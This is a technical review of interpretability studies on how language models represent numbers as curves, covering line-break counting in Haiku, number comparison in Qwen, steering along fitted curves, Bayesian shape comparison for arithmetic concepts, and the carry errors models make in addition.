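The better evidence comes from how attention heads use the curve. A head scores each earlier token by taking a dot product between a linear function of the current activation and a linear function of the earlier one. The token for a line break carries the width of the line it ends, on a curve similar to the one for counts. Suppose that counts and widths both lay on a circle, with 2.4 degrees per character. A head could turn the count forward by eight characters before taking the dot product. The score for count i and width k would then be

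cos(2.4° × (i + 8 − k)),

which is highest when eight characters remain, whatever the width. With several circles, the head turns each by its own angle and adds the cosines. These rotations form a single linear map that slides the whole curve along itself. Gurnee and colleagues show that a curve built from waves allows such a map, while most other curves that bend as much do not.

If the count and the width were each represented along a straight line, their dot product would be the product of the two, up to shifts and scaling. The table compares that product with the score from one circle and with the average score from three circles, which together take up six dimensions. The second and third circles turn two and three times as fast as the first.

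| Count and width | Characters left | Product | One circle | Three circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 50 | 20 | 1,500 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| 42 and 50 | 8 | 2,100 | 1 | 1 |
| 48 and 50 | 2 | 2,400 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 42 and 80 | 38 | 3,360 | 0.31 | −0.44 |

The product is largest for the line with the most room left, so it can't signal that the end is near. One circle gives a peak in the right place, and three circles make the peak sharper.

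Haiku's weights match this account. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for each count and each width and compared their directions. In the residual stream, the probe for a count is most similar to the probe for the equal width, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. After the linear maps of one "boundary head" are applied, the cosine reaches about 1, and the probe for each count now matches the probe for a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no pattern.

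One boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain, because its output is similar for 5 and 17. Haiku has several such heads with different offsets. Each head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but the sum of their outputs traces a curve in two dimensions that separates the values across the range.

Gurnee and colleagues give a second reason for the curve. Placing 150 evenly spaced counts on a straight line requires either very long vectors or very small steps. Transformers rescale their activations before each operation, which removes much of the information in a vector's length. A curve can keep all the vectors at a similar length and still separate neighbouring counts.

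### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses these representations, Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the main directions of the count curve at one early layer. The loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break. They then changed the count in the "aluminum" example by subtracting the average activation for 42 and adding the average for another count, at three adjacent early layers and the last two tokens. Editing only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Similar edits to the two-dimensional representation of characters remaining also worked.

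These edits show that the six dimensions represent the count. They are weaker evidence that the curve's shape matters, because every inserted average already lay on the curve. Inserting a point off the curve would show whether it does.

The researchers also used their knowledge of the mechanism to predict what would disrupt it. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. As expected, inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings, and most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it were mostly related to code, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction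 more. This supports the account of how Haiku counts, though it doesn't test the shape of the curve.

The last step of the task, deciding whether the next word fits on the line, needs little curvature. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, each only moderately curved. When the two vectors are added, a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a random line break above a random non-break 91 per cent of the time. Haiku therefore uses a strongly curved representation to measure distance and a nearly straight one to compare two small numbers.

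### Choosing the larger of two numbers

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, compares numbers. Each prompt gave one worked example and then asked for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. The researchers recorded its activations on 1,000 random pairs and their reversals, for a total of 2,000 ordered pairs. They used 128 other examples to find directions and 400 more to test them.

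Hindupur and colleagues changed which number the model chose by patching its activations. For example, they took activations from a prompt with 99 and 61 and inserted them into a prompt with 12 and 61. They counted a patch as successful only if the model then answered with the smaller number in the second prompt, which here was 12. A successful patch therefore transferred the information that the first number was larger, but not the value 99.

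They describe the computation in four steps:

1. At layer 13, the first number's size lies along a direction **u** at that number's token. Position along **u** rises roughly with the logarithm of the number, although the activations as a whole form a curve.
2. In layer 14, one attention head looks back from the second number to the first, whatever its value, and copies its size along a new direction, **v₁**. The second number already lies along **v₂**.
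3. The residual stream adds the two, which gives a point in a plane: **x** = **v₁**f₁(y₁) + **v₂**f₂(y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers and f₁ and f₂ describe their spacing.
4. Twelve neurons, six in layer 14 and six in layer 15, turn that point into an answer.

The copying step matters because **u** and **v₂** overlap. Adding two numbers along the same direction would mix their sizes, because a total of 80 could come from 60 + 20 or 20 + 60. The cosine between **v₁** and **v₂** is only −0.08, so the plane keeps the numbers separate. A straight line in the plane divides pairs whose first number is larger from the rest. When the researchers moved an activation around the plane, the model's choice changed near that line.

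The plane alone doesn't give a yes-or-no answer. The point for 99 and 10 lies far from the dividing line and the point for 51 and 50 lies very close to it, but the model's output has to be equally definite for both. This is probably why the model needs the neurons. Some layer 14 neurons respond only to certain ranges of the numbers, and others compare the numbers within a limited range. Layer 15 neurons combine these local results, respond positively whenever the second number is larger, and write the result along a single direction in the residual stream.

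The table gives interchange intervention accuracy, judged by the first digit of the answer. Each column shows which number differed between the two prompts.

| What the researchers replaced | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Direction **u**, layer 13 | 94.0% | – |
| Whole activation at the first number, layer 13 | 7.2% | – |
| Direction **v₁**, in the head's output | 46.0% | 0% |
| Direction **v₂**, layer 13 | 0% | 79.0% |
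| Plane of **v₁** and **v₂**, layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole activation at the second number, after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| Answer direction, layer 15 | 100% | 65.5% |

The plane is the most convincing result, since two dimensions out of 3,584 do nearly as well as the whole activation. The result for **u** needs more caution. Replacing the whole activation at the first number also changes its component along **u**, so if that replacement fails 93 per cent of the time, something else in the activation must counteract the change along **u**. Hindupur and colleagues found **u** with distributed alignment search, which can select directions that work when patched but that the model doesn't normally rely on. They acknowledge this risk of "shortcuts" and point to the head and neurons as further evidence. A second training run produced almost the same direction (cosine 0.99), but a shortcut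 could be equally repeatable.

Hindupur and colleagues picked 12 of the 37,888 neurons in the two layers, and freezing them greatly reduced the effect of patching the plane. As a control, they froze 12 random neurons. They don't claim that the plane is necessary, because the model might still compare numbers another way without it.

### Three numbers

With three numbers, the model seems to compute whether each one is the largest so far. For 40, 70 and 55, this is true of 70 but not 55. For 40, 70 and 90, it is true of both 70 and 90. The last number for which it is true is always the maximum. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model may search for the maximum this way, but they haven't worked out how it reads the final answer.

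The researchers studied 1,500 number triples and tested their patches on 400 others. Patches seldom changed the answer completely, so they measured how far each patch shifted the scores of the two candidate answers. At the third number, the sizes of all three numbers again lie along straight directions, and two attention heads help to bring them together. Patching the second number's direction there had little effect. This fits the account, because the model has already compared the first two numbers at an earlier token. At the last token, patching two principal components in layer 20 shifted the scores as much as patching the whole activation.

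The study covers one model, one operation and a fixed style of prompt. It uses only two-digit numbers, except in a check of the number directions on three-digit numbers. The choice of pairs is a more important limit. Qwen reads each digit as a separate token, so the researchers paired numbers with different first digits to identify the answer from its first token. In the patching experiments, the numbers also differed by more than 10. The model can identify 99 as larger than 98, but these experiments don't show that it uses the same straight directions to do so.

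### When a straight direction is enough

The two studies agree, despite their seemingly contradictory titles, once one considers what each task needs. Any coordinate that always increases with a number preserves order, however unevenly it spaces the numbers. If the same increasing function f encodes both numbers, then y₁ > y₂ exactly when f(y₁) − f(y₂) > 0, and a linear readout can compute that difference. Logarithmic spacing therefore still allows comparison, but it makes close pairs of large numbers harder to separate. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 98 and 99 is about a ninth of the gap between 10 and 11.

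Haiku has to detect a particular distance from the end of the line, for any width up to 150. Order alone isn't enough, because counts of 30 and 48 are both below 50. The model needs a signal that peaks near the end of the line, with fine resolution over a long range. A straight direction also lacks periodic information, so base-10 addition for months and weekdays needs circles as well.

The argument that a straight coordinate can't detect distance applies only to the dot products inside attention. Some of Qwen's neurons respond when the two numbers are close together, using a plane built from straight directions. A model could therefore detect the end of a line from straight coordinates if it first brought the count and width together and then used neurons. The need for fine resolution may better explain Haiku's curve.

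### Steering along the curve

Steering usually moves an activation along a straight line between two averages. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft and colleagues compared this with steering along a fitted curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. At layer 28, they fitted one spline to the average activations for the answers and another to the average output probabilities.

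Distances along the two curves correlate at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlate less strongly with distances along the output curve, at 0.36 to 0.89. The high correlations for the long sequences are partly due to the shared order of the items. Two curves that pass through the same hundred ages in the same order will usually have strongly correlated distances, because distance along each curve grows with the number of steps between two ages.

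For every pair of answers, Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model along a curve and along a straight line, testing 50 points on each path and averaging the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any day.

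To measure how unnatural an output was, they found the closest point on the output curve and calculated

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

where p is the steered distribution and q is the natural one. The measure is zero when the two match. The table gives its total along the path.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
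| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve was closer to the model's natural behaviour in every task, by a factor of 2.8 on average. The absolute values are harder to interpret, but if each total is an average over the path, as the paper's formula indicates, a score of 5.21 for ages means that the steered and natural outputs hardly overlapped.

Part of the advantage also comes from how the researchers built the path. A curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so those answers are expected to appear along the way. Short straight segments joining the same averages might work equally well. Testing them would show whether the curve's smoothness matters or only the averages it passes through.

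The reverse experiment avoids this problem. The researchers chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. In all four tasks, the fitted activation curve matched the activations they found better than a straight line did. The R² was 0.77 for the curve against 0.42 for the line on weekdays, 0.75 against 0.32 on months, 0.78 against 0.23 on letters and 0.47 against 0.24 on ages. This is good evidence that the curve is related to the model's answers, though the evidence is weaker for ages.

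The researcher also supplies the order of the points when fitting a spline. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), a later study of weekdays, checked that order by finding the shortest round trip through the seven weekday averages. The trip followed calendar order for every curve in the study, so the order was present in the activations.

None of this shows that Llama uses the curve to do the arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues found that the model combines the inputs at layer 18, and it has largely computed its answer by layer 28 of 32. Wurgaft and colleagues leave controlling intermediate quantities to future work.

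### How a value is laid out and how it is read out

Steering along a straight path can also change something other than the intended value. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the list's mean and spread. As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve.

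The researchers then tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500. Moving halfway along the straight line from the average activation for 300 to the average for 700 shifted the mean but also spread the predictions out much more. Following the curve largely preserved the spread. The increased spread along the straight line is clearer evidence of a side effect than the jumps between weekdays, because the researchers could measure spread separately from the mean.

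Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the mean. The probes were 87 per cent accurate at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last, but a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means worked less well the further along the curve they applied it. They distinguish how the model lays out a value (where the activations lie) from how the value can be read out (the direction that best separates it from another value).

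The best directions for probing and steering can differ even when the number is represented along a straight line. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (n + e, e), where n is the number and e is unrelated variation that averages zero. As n changes, the average activation moves along (1, 0). A probe using the direction (1, −1) recovers n exactly, because (n + e) − e = n. But adding a multiple of (1, −1) to the activation would change e as well as n, so this perfect probe would be a poor direction for steering. This is an example of Yao and colleagues' point that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object.

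The same distinction helps explain Qwen's curve. At the first number, the principal component along which the activations vary most had little effect on the comparison, while **u** had a large effect. The curve describes how the model arranges the numbers, but the comparison depends on only one direction in that arrangement, and a plot of the activations wouldn't have shown which one.

It also explains why straight edits worked for Qwen and caused problems in Llama. In Qwen, Hindupur and colleagues changed one or two directions and left the rest of the activation alone. They only needed the model to choose between two numbers, so there were no intermediate answers to pass through. Steering Llama between weekdays moves across a strongly bent curve and has to produce sensible answers along the way. The choice of path matters little over a short or gently bent stretch. *PersonaManifold* (2026),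 which steers a model between personas, found that the straight and curved paths nearly coincide where the surface is locally flat. It recommends dividing the distance along the surface by the straight-line distance to judge when following the curve is worthwhile.

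## Which shape fits best and which concept it belongs to

A curve that a researcher finds for one concept may represent another, because related quantities change together. In 23 × 17 = 391, the answer's last digit, 1, is the last digit of 3 × 7 = 21. If a model arranged the products of last digits along a curve, sorting its activations by the answer's last digit would also reveal a shape, even if the model didn't represent that digit separately.

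In the preprint *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar and colleagues test four claims about a concept in turn: decodability (the activations differ between the concept's values), shape (the activations follow a particular curve), ownership (the shape belongs to that concept rather than a related one) and causal use (the model's output depends on the shape).

They studied GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, the same models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix. Each prompt asked for the sum or product of two numbers from 0 to 99 and ended with "=". The researchers recorded the activation at that final token in five layers. They started with all 10,000 sums and the 3,023 products that every model writes as a single token, then kept only the problems each model answered correctly, which were 77 to 99.6 per cent of the sums and 91 to 97 per cent of the products.

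The 108 concepts include the two input numbers (the operands), their digits, carries, parity and the digits of the answer. Kumar and colleagues call each combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing setting a cell. There are three preprocessing settings, one of which leaves the activations unchanged. Each setting has 1,620 cells, for a total of 4,860.

### Decoding the last digit

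To look for the last digit of a product, Kumar and colleagues sort the problems into ten groups by that digit and average the activations in each group. For example, 23 × 17 = 391 and 3 × 7 = 21 both go into the group for 1. They then find the directions along which the ten averages differ most. There are at most nine such directions, because ten points fit in a nine-dimensional space.

Because some differences between averages arise by chance, the researchers shuffle the digits among the problems 1,000 times and repeat the calculation each time. They keep the leading directions along which the real averages vary more than the shuffled averages do in 99 per cent of the shuffles. These directions form the probe subspace, and a concept counts as decodable if they keep at least one direction for it.

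Without preprocessing, 89 per cent of the 1,620 cells passed. Of the 175 that failed, 155 lacked data, because fewer than two values of the concept had 30 correctly answered problems. Among the cells with enough data, 98.6 per cent passed. The test is easy to pass because, with thousands of problems, even a small difference between averages is statistically significant, so passing is weak evidence of how the model represents a concept.

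The probe subspaces also overlap. For about 80 per cent of concept pairs in addition and 90 per cent in multiplication, the closest directions of the two subspaces were more alike than those of random subspaces of the same size. Kumar and colleagues attribute part of the overlap to the arithmetic, since many of the concepts depend on the same digits.

### A score that penalises flexibility

A formula with more parameters can always fit the data at least as closely, so we can't choose between shapes by how closely they fit. Bayesian statisticians instead use the evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under a formula, averaged over all the parameter values considered possible before seeing the data.

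*Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) illustrates the idea with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4" reproduces it exactly, and so does a certain cubic formula. If the first number and the step can each be any whole number from −50 to 50, one of the 10,201 combinations gives this sequence, a probability of about 0.0001. The cubic formula needs three fractions as well as the first number, and so few of the possible settings give the sequence that the probability is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The evidence therefore favours "add 4" by about forty million to one.

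Kumar and colleagues apply this score to the coordinates z of each activation in the probe subspace, which they write as

z = Wᵀφ(v) + noise.

Here v is the value of the concept, φ(v) lists the features of a candidate shape, and the weights W place that shape in the subspace. Averaging over the possible weights gives the evidence. The table lists the seven candidates. In it, s is v rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and ω is 360° divided by the period. The last column gives the number of cells, pooled over the three settings, in which each candidate had the highest evidence.

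| Candidate | Features, apart from a constant | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic baseline | s, s², s³ | 13 |
| Line | s | 0 |
| Circle | cos ωv, sin ωv | 4 |
| Open helix | cos ωv, sin ωv, s | 2 |
| Concentric shape | A circle whose radius drifts by a fixed amount | 0 |
| Torus | Two circles with different periods | 230 |
| Ribbon | cos ωv, sin ωv, s, s·cos ωv, s·sin ωv | 1,208 |

The ribbon is a helix whose radius grows or shrinks steadily with the value. The torus candidate is also a curve, since a single value fixes both angles. It differs from the torus in small networks that do addition, where the two angles come from two separate numbers. With periods of 10 and 5, the torus candidate consists of two of the circles in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix.

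A named shape must beat the cubic baseline by 5 nats (natural-log units), a factor of e⁵, or about 148. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) describes a ratio above 150 as very strong evidence. For a comparison to count as "strongly supported", the best shape must also beat the runner-up by 5 nats and pass checks for stability, shuffled values and error on held-out problems. In all 338 strongly supported comparisons, the best shape was a ribbon or a torus.

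The 5-nat threshold hardly matters. Among the six main concepts for each task, the median gap in strongly supported comparisons was 10,866 nats. The penalty for flexibility is also small compared with that gap. By MacKay's approximation, a weight that the data narrow to a hundredth of its original range adds a penalty of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The ribbon has two more features than the cubic, so in nine dimensions it has 18 more weights, which would add about 83 nats.

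The gaps are so large partly because there are thousands of problems. But the problems fall into only ten groups by last digit, so the shape only has to fit ten averages. Adding more problems makes those averages more precise but doesn't add new positions to the curve. The held-out check has the same weakness, because it leaves out some problems while others with the same last digit remain in the fit. A better test of the shape would be to leave out all the answers that end in 7 and predict where they should lie.

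### Two circles can pass for a ribbon

Kass and Raftery note that a gap in log evidence measures how much better one formula predicts the data than another, and that neither formula has to be true. So the result shows only that the ribbon and torus predict the activations better than the other candidates. Both have more features than the others, so they could score higher by capturing parts of some richer shape. Feature count can't be the whole explanation, because the torus scored higher than the more flexible ribbon in many cells.

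The most obvious candidate missing from Kumar and colleagues' set is Kantamneni and Tegmark's multi-period helix. The set includes a helix with one period, but nothing that joins a line to two circles. MacKay makes the general point that researchers can use Bayesian methods to rank models but not to work out which models to invent.

A calculation for the ten digits shows why the omission matters. Suppose the digits lie on two circles of constant radius, one of period 10 and one of period 5. An open helix of period 10, fitted by least squares, reproduces only 24 per cent of the variation on the period-5 circle. A ribbon of period 10 reproduces 94 per cent, because over a single turn its extra features closely resemble waves of twice the frequency. The ribbon would therefore fit much better than the open helix, even though nothing in the data widens or narrows.

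The torus would fit these two circles perfectly. If the digits also had a straight coordinate, the torus would capture only 81 per cent of it, but the ribbon would capture all of it. Either shape could therefore fit best when the digits form a line with two circles. For the last digit of a product, the ribbon had the highest evidence in GPT-J and Llama, and the torus had the highest in Pythia, but the models may well differ less than this suggests.

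The comparison is still good evidence that a plain circle or a single-period helix is too simple at the final token. It isn't evidence against the multi-period helix, and the torus's success fits well with that account. The cubic is also a weaker baseline than Kantamneni and Tegmark's polynomial, which had as many terms as their helix.

### Removing the related concepts

To test which concept a shape belongs to, Kumar and colleagues follow the written method of multiplication. For 23 × 17, one multiplies the last digits, 3 × 7 = 21, writes the 1 and carries the 2. In the tens column, 3 × 1 and 2 × 7 add up to a column sum of 17. Adding the carry gives a running sum of 19, so one writes the 9 and carries the 1. The hundreds column is 2 × 1 plus that carry, or 3, so the product is 391.

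Before running the experiments, the researchers listed the quantities from which the written method computes each concept. For the last digit of a product, the list contains both operands, their last digits, the product of those digits (the units partial product), the units column sum and the carry. They find the probe subspace of each listed concept, delete all those directions from the activations and refit the selected shape. If g is the evidence gap over the cubic before the removal and g⊥ the gap afterwards, they calculate

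Δ = g − g⊥.

A negative Δ means that the gap grew and the shape belongs to the concept, because a concept's own shape should stand out more clearly once the related structure is removed. Otherwise, the shape is inherited.

Of the 1,330 shapes tested, 253 (19 per cent) were owned and 1,077 (81 per cent) were inherited. More than two thirds of the shapes tested had met only the basic requirements on evidence and correlation. The table breaks down the results by kind of concept. Its last column counts the cells that also passed the stricter shape checks and the causal test.

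| Kind of concept | Owned | Share owned | Passed all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger or smaller operand, or their difference | 108 of 252 | 43% | 10 |
| Whole sum in addition | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 |
| Running sums | 49 of 180 | 27% | 7 |
| Operands | 25 of 124 | 20% | 17 |
| Column sums | 30 of 151 | 20% | 7 |
| Operand digits | 33 of 298 | 11% | 2 |
| Partial products | 5 of 98 | 5% | 3 |
| Answer digits | 0 of 129 | 0% | 0 |
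| Carries | 0 of 88 | 0% | 0 |

The last digit of a product was inherited in all 30 cells tested, but the method almost guarantees this result. A product ends in 1 only if its units partial product is 1, 21 or 81, so the average activation for the last digit 1 is a weighted average of the averages for those three partial products. The same holds for the other digits. Every direction that separates the last digits is therefore among the directions that separate the partial products, so deleting the partial-product directions also deletes the last-digit ones.

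This would happen even if the model had a circle dedicated to the last digit, because the partial products would also differ along that circle. The argument is exact only if the researchers keep every direction and every value of the partial product, and they drop a few. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the removal can take away directions that belong to the concept itself. We should therefore expect an inherited result for any quantity that a single listed concept determines, so such a result can't show that the model lacks a separate representation.

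By the same argument, an operand's digits should always be inherited, since the operand determines them. Yet 33 of the 298 results for operand digits were owned. The removal was probably incomplete in these cases, either because the operand's probe subspace left out some directions or because the researchers dropped operand values with fewer than 30 problems.

The rule is also strict, because a shape would count as inherited if its evidence gap fell from 10,000 nats to 9,000, even though it would still beat the cubic by far more than the threshold. Many inherited shapes seem to survive the removal in some form. For the main concepts, the removal eliminated an average of 89 per cent of the variance in inherited cells, but the correlation between the refitted shape and the concept's values stayed about the same.

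The opposite mistake is to assign a shape to the wrong concept because the list omits the right one. Kumar and colleagues present the column sum of the tens digits in addition as their example of a concept that passes all four tests. In layer 20 of GPT-J, removing the two tens digits raised the column sum's evidence gap from 29,580 to 55,758 nats. But the list for this column sum doesn't include the whole sum a + b, which Kantamneni and Tegmark found on a helix at the same token.

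If the tens digits add up to c, the whole sum a + b lies between 10c and 10c + 18. A circle of period 100 for the whole sum would therefore appear as a circle of period 10 for c, at about 97 per cent of its original size. Removing the two tens digits would leave this circle almost intact, because a wave in a + b averages out over all the values of b. After the removal, the 19 column sums did wind around about twice, as they would on such a circle. The shape may therefore belong to the whole sum. Repeating the test with a + b on the list would help settle this, but the whole sum also determines much of the column sum, so an inherited result would again be hard to interpret.

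The removal is linear, so it deletes only the directions along which a related concept's averages differ. A model can also hold information about an operand in combinations that average out, such as a wave in a + b, and the removal leaves this information in place.

### Changing the shape's directions

The fourth test uses the directions that the selected shape occupies, at most five of them, which Kumar and colleagues call the manifold basis. With these directions as the columns of a matrix P, the two interventions on an activation h are

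ablation: h − PPᵀ(h − h̄)

patching: h + PPᵀ(h̃ − h),

where h̄ is the average activation and h̃ comes from another problem. For 23 × 17, ablation removes whatever separates answers ending in 1 from the rest within those directions. Patching replaces it with the corresponding part of, say, 12 × 12 = 144.

The researchers measure how much ablation changes an answer's score, then subtract the average change from ablating five random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. They call the shape causally active if the difference for the correct answer is at least 0.5. The table shows the four results for the last digit of a product.

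| Model | Decodable | Shape with the highest evidence | Ownership | Mean change in the correct answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Yes | Ribbon | Inherited | −0.78 |
| Llama | Yes | Ribbon | Inherited | −0.40 |
| Pythia | Yes | Torus | Inherited | −0.82 |

The last digit therefore passes the causal test on average in two models, although it fails the ownership test in all three.

Across the 1,330 cells, ablating the whole probe subspace lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, and ablating the manifold basis lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61 per cent as much. This ratio was 69 per cent in GPT-J, 60 per cent in Pythia and 42 per cent in Llama. The manifold basis has at most five dimensions and the probe subspace has a median of nine, so the selected shapes capture directions that affect accuracy.

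For the main concepts in GPT-J's additions, ablating the manifold basis caused a drop of 1.2 points at layer 4 and 39 points at layer 14. The larger drop at layer 14 fits Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that attention heads copy the two numbers to the final token mostly in layers 9 to 14.

The random subspaces are a weak control, however. Five random directions out of 4,096 hold on average about 0.1 per cent of an activation's variance, so replacing them has little effect on the model. Kumar and colleagues note that they matched the number of dimensions but not the variance. They also didn't compare the manifold basis with five other directions from the same probe subspace, so the 61 per cent could reflect how much variance the manifold basis holds rather than the shape used to choose it.

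The patching measure has a similar weakness. If the patched directions held only the last digit, inserting their values from a problem whose answer is 144 into 23 × 17, which equals 391, should produce 394. The researchers instead measured the model's score for 144, the other problem's whole answer. That score rose for the main concepts in both tasks, by an average of 1.02 more than with random patches. The rise shows that the directions carry information the model uses, but it doesn't isolate the last digit.

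Owned and inherited shapes were causally active about equally often, in 41 and 42 per cent of cells respectively. This makes sense given how much the probe subspaces overlap. Ablating the directions of the last digit also damages the representation of the partial product, and the answer may depend on either one. An intervention can therefore confirm that a direction affects the answer without identifying which concept the direction represents.

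### How much the counts can support

Of the 1,330 cells, 46 passed all four tests. They come from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, five of which passed under all three preprocessing settings. If the stricter shape checks, ownership and causal activity were unrelated, their separate pass rates would give about 33 such cells. Passing one test therefore gives fairly little information about whether a cell will pass the others.

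The cells aren't independent, because the same concept appears at several layers and in all three settings. Some concepts are also the same quantity under different names. In multiplication, for example, the units partial product, the units column sum and the units running sum are identical. Kumar and colleagues therefore don't test their counts for significance. When they resampled whole concepts, the 95 per cent interval was 13 to 25 per cent for the owned share and 54 to 67 per cent for the share of the causal effect. These intervals reflect variation among concepts but don't account for errors in the lists of related concepts or the choice of shapes. The researchers plan to release their code and the result for each cell with the final version of the paper, which would let others try different lists and shapes.

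The result that depends least on these choices is that decoding a concept reveals little about how a model represents it, since almost every concept with enough data was decodable and most of the subspaces overlapped. The interventions also give good evidence that a few directions at the final token carry much of the information the models need for arithmetic. The 81 per cent figure is a much less reliable estimate of how often researchers credit a shape to the wrong concept, because the arithmetic makes many of the inherited results almost unavoidable. Problems chosen to break the link between two concepts would test more directly which one a shape belongs to. For example, 23 + 48 and 27 + 44 have the same sum, and the numbers being added have the same tens digits but different last digits. A representation of the whole sum should therefore be the same for both problems, while a representation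 of the operands should differ.

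## What addition errors reveal about the geometry

A model's mistakes are evidence about how it represents numbers. If numbers lie on a curve and noise moves an activation a short way along it, the model should output a neighbouring value. Which values are neighbours depends on the curve's shape, so different shapes should lead to different mistakes. The table shows possible mistakes when the correct answer is 833.

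| What goes wrong | Likely wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Small slip on a line for the whole number | 832, 834 |
| Small slip on a circle for the tens digit | 823, 843 |
| Loss of the tens digit's period-5 part, with its parity intact | 813, 853, 873, 893 |
| Wrong carry into the tens column | 823, 843 |

The second and fourth rows are the same, so we can't tell from the size of an error whether it came from a slip on a digit circle or a wrong carry. The wrong answers in Levy and Geva's study were mostly off by exact multiples of 10 or 100, and either mistake could have caused them.

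When language models make addition errors, a digit is often off by one. After Singh and Strouse (2024) accounted for the main source of error in their tests in *Tokenization counts*, 77 of the 81 remaining wrong answers were off by one. The error was nearly always in the last digit of a three-digit token, the digit that receives a carry from the next token.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found a similar pattern when larger models from 2025 added two numbers of up to 100 digits. They call an error a close carry if the model carries from a column that sums to 9, or fails to carry from one that sums to 10. Close carries and misaligned numbers together account for 88 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63 per cent of GPT-5's and 92 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On problems with 15 places where a close carry could occur, several models failed roughly as if the chance of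 error at each place were independent of the others.

### Clusters, strands and paths

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, looked for the source of these errors in the activations of Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model that writes each digit as a separate token. They gave it 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers and recorded the final-layer activation just before each digit of the answer. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so the digits before every recorded activation were correct. Most of the analysis concerns the fifth digit, for which they chose sums so that carries of 0, 1 and 2 were equally common.

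They plotted the activations with UMAP, a method that links each point to its nearest neighbours in the full space and then arranges the points in two dimensions so that linked points stay close. The plot has ten clusters, one for each digit the model writes. Each cluster contains separate strands for the three possible carries. In the cluster for 3, for example, one strand holds columns that sum to 3 with no carry, another holds columns that sum to 2 with a carry of 1, and the third holds columns that sum to 1 with a carry of 2. (Only the last digit of the column sum matters here, so 11 and 21 count as 1.)

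Activations with the same column sum form a path that runs from cluster to cluster, which Wen and colleagues call an iso-raw-sum trajectory. If the column sums to 1, the path passes through the clusters for 1, 2 and 3 as the carry rises from 0 to 2. The activations for wrong answers mostly lie in the sparse stretches between clusters. Wen and colleagues interpret such an error as a slip along the path, in which the model has the right column sum but the wrong carry.

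Two results support this interpretation. At the fifth digit, 657 of the model's 705 errors were off by one. A probe could read the exact column sum, from 0 to 27, with 89 per cent accuracy on data in which half of the model's digits were wrong.

### The carry potential

A carry is a whole number, but Wen and colleagues propose that the model first estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential. It is the weighted sum of the columns to the right:

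Φ = (sum of the next column)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + …

The true carry is the integer part of Φ. In 123 + 392 + 136, the columns sum to 5, 14 and 11. For the hundreds digit,

Φ = 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51,

so the carry is 1 and the digit is 5 + 1 = 6, as in the correct answer, 651. Dropping the hundreds digits gives the same result, since 23 + 92 + 36 = 151 and 151/100 = 1.51.

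In their model of errors, the network's estimate equals Φ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the network rounds the estimate down to get the carry. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the chance of a wrong carry is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers a missed carry and the second an extra one.

If the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.05, a potential of 0.95 is one standard deviation below 1, so the chance of a wrong carry is 16 per cent. At a potential of 0.5, the noise would have to exceed ten standard deviations, which practically never happens. The fitted σ was 0.05 for sums of three numbers, 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. The table applies the formula to these values.

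| Numbers added | σ | Φ = 0.5 | Φ = 0.9 | Φ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.05 | Practically 0 | 2% | 16% |
| Four | 0.12 | 0.003% | 20% | 34% |
| Five | 0.25 | 5% | 34% | 42% |

The paper's sample problem shows an error of this type. The correct sum is 1,315,288,899,060, but the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. At the first wrong digit, the potential was 0.899, so the carry should have been 0, but the model wrote the digit that a carry of 1 would give.

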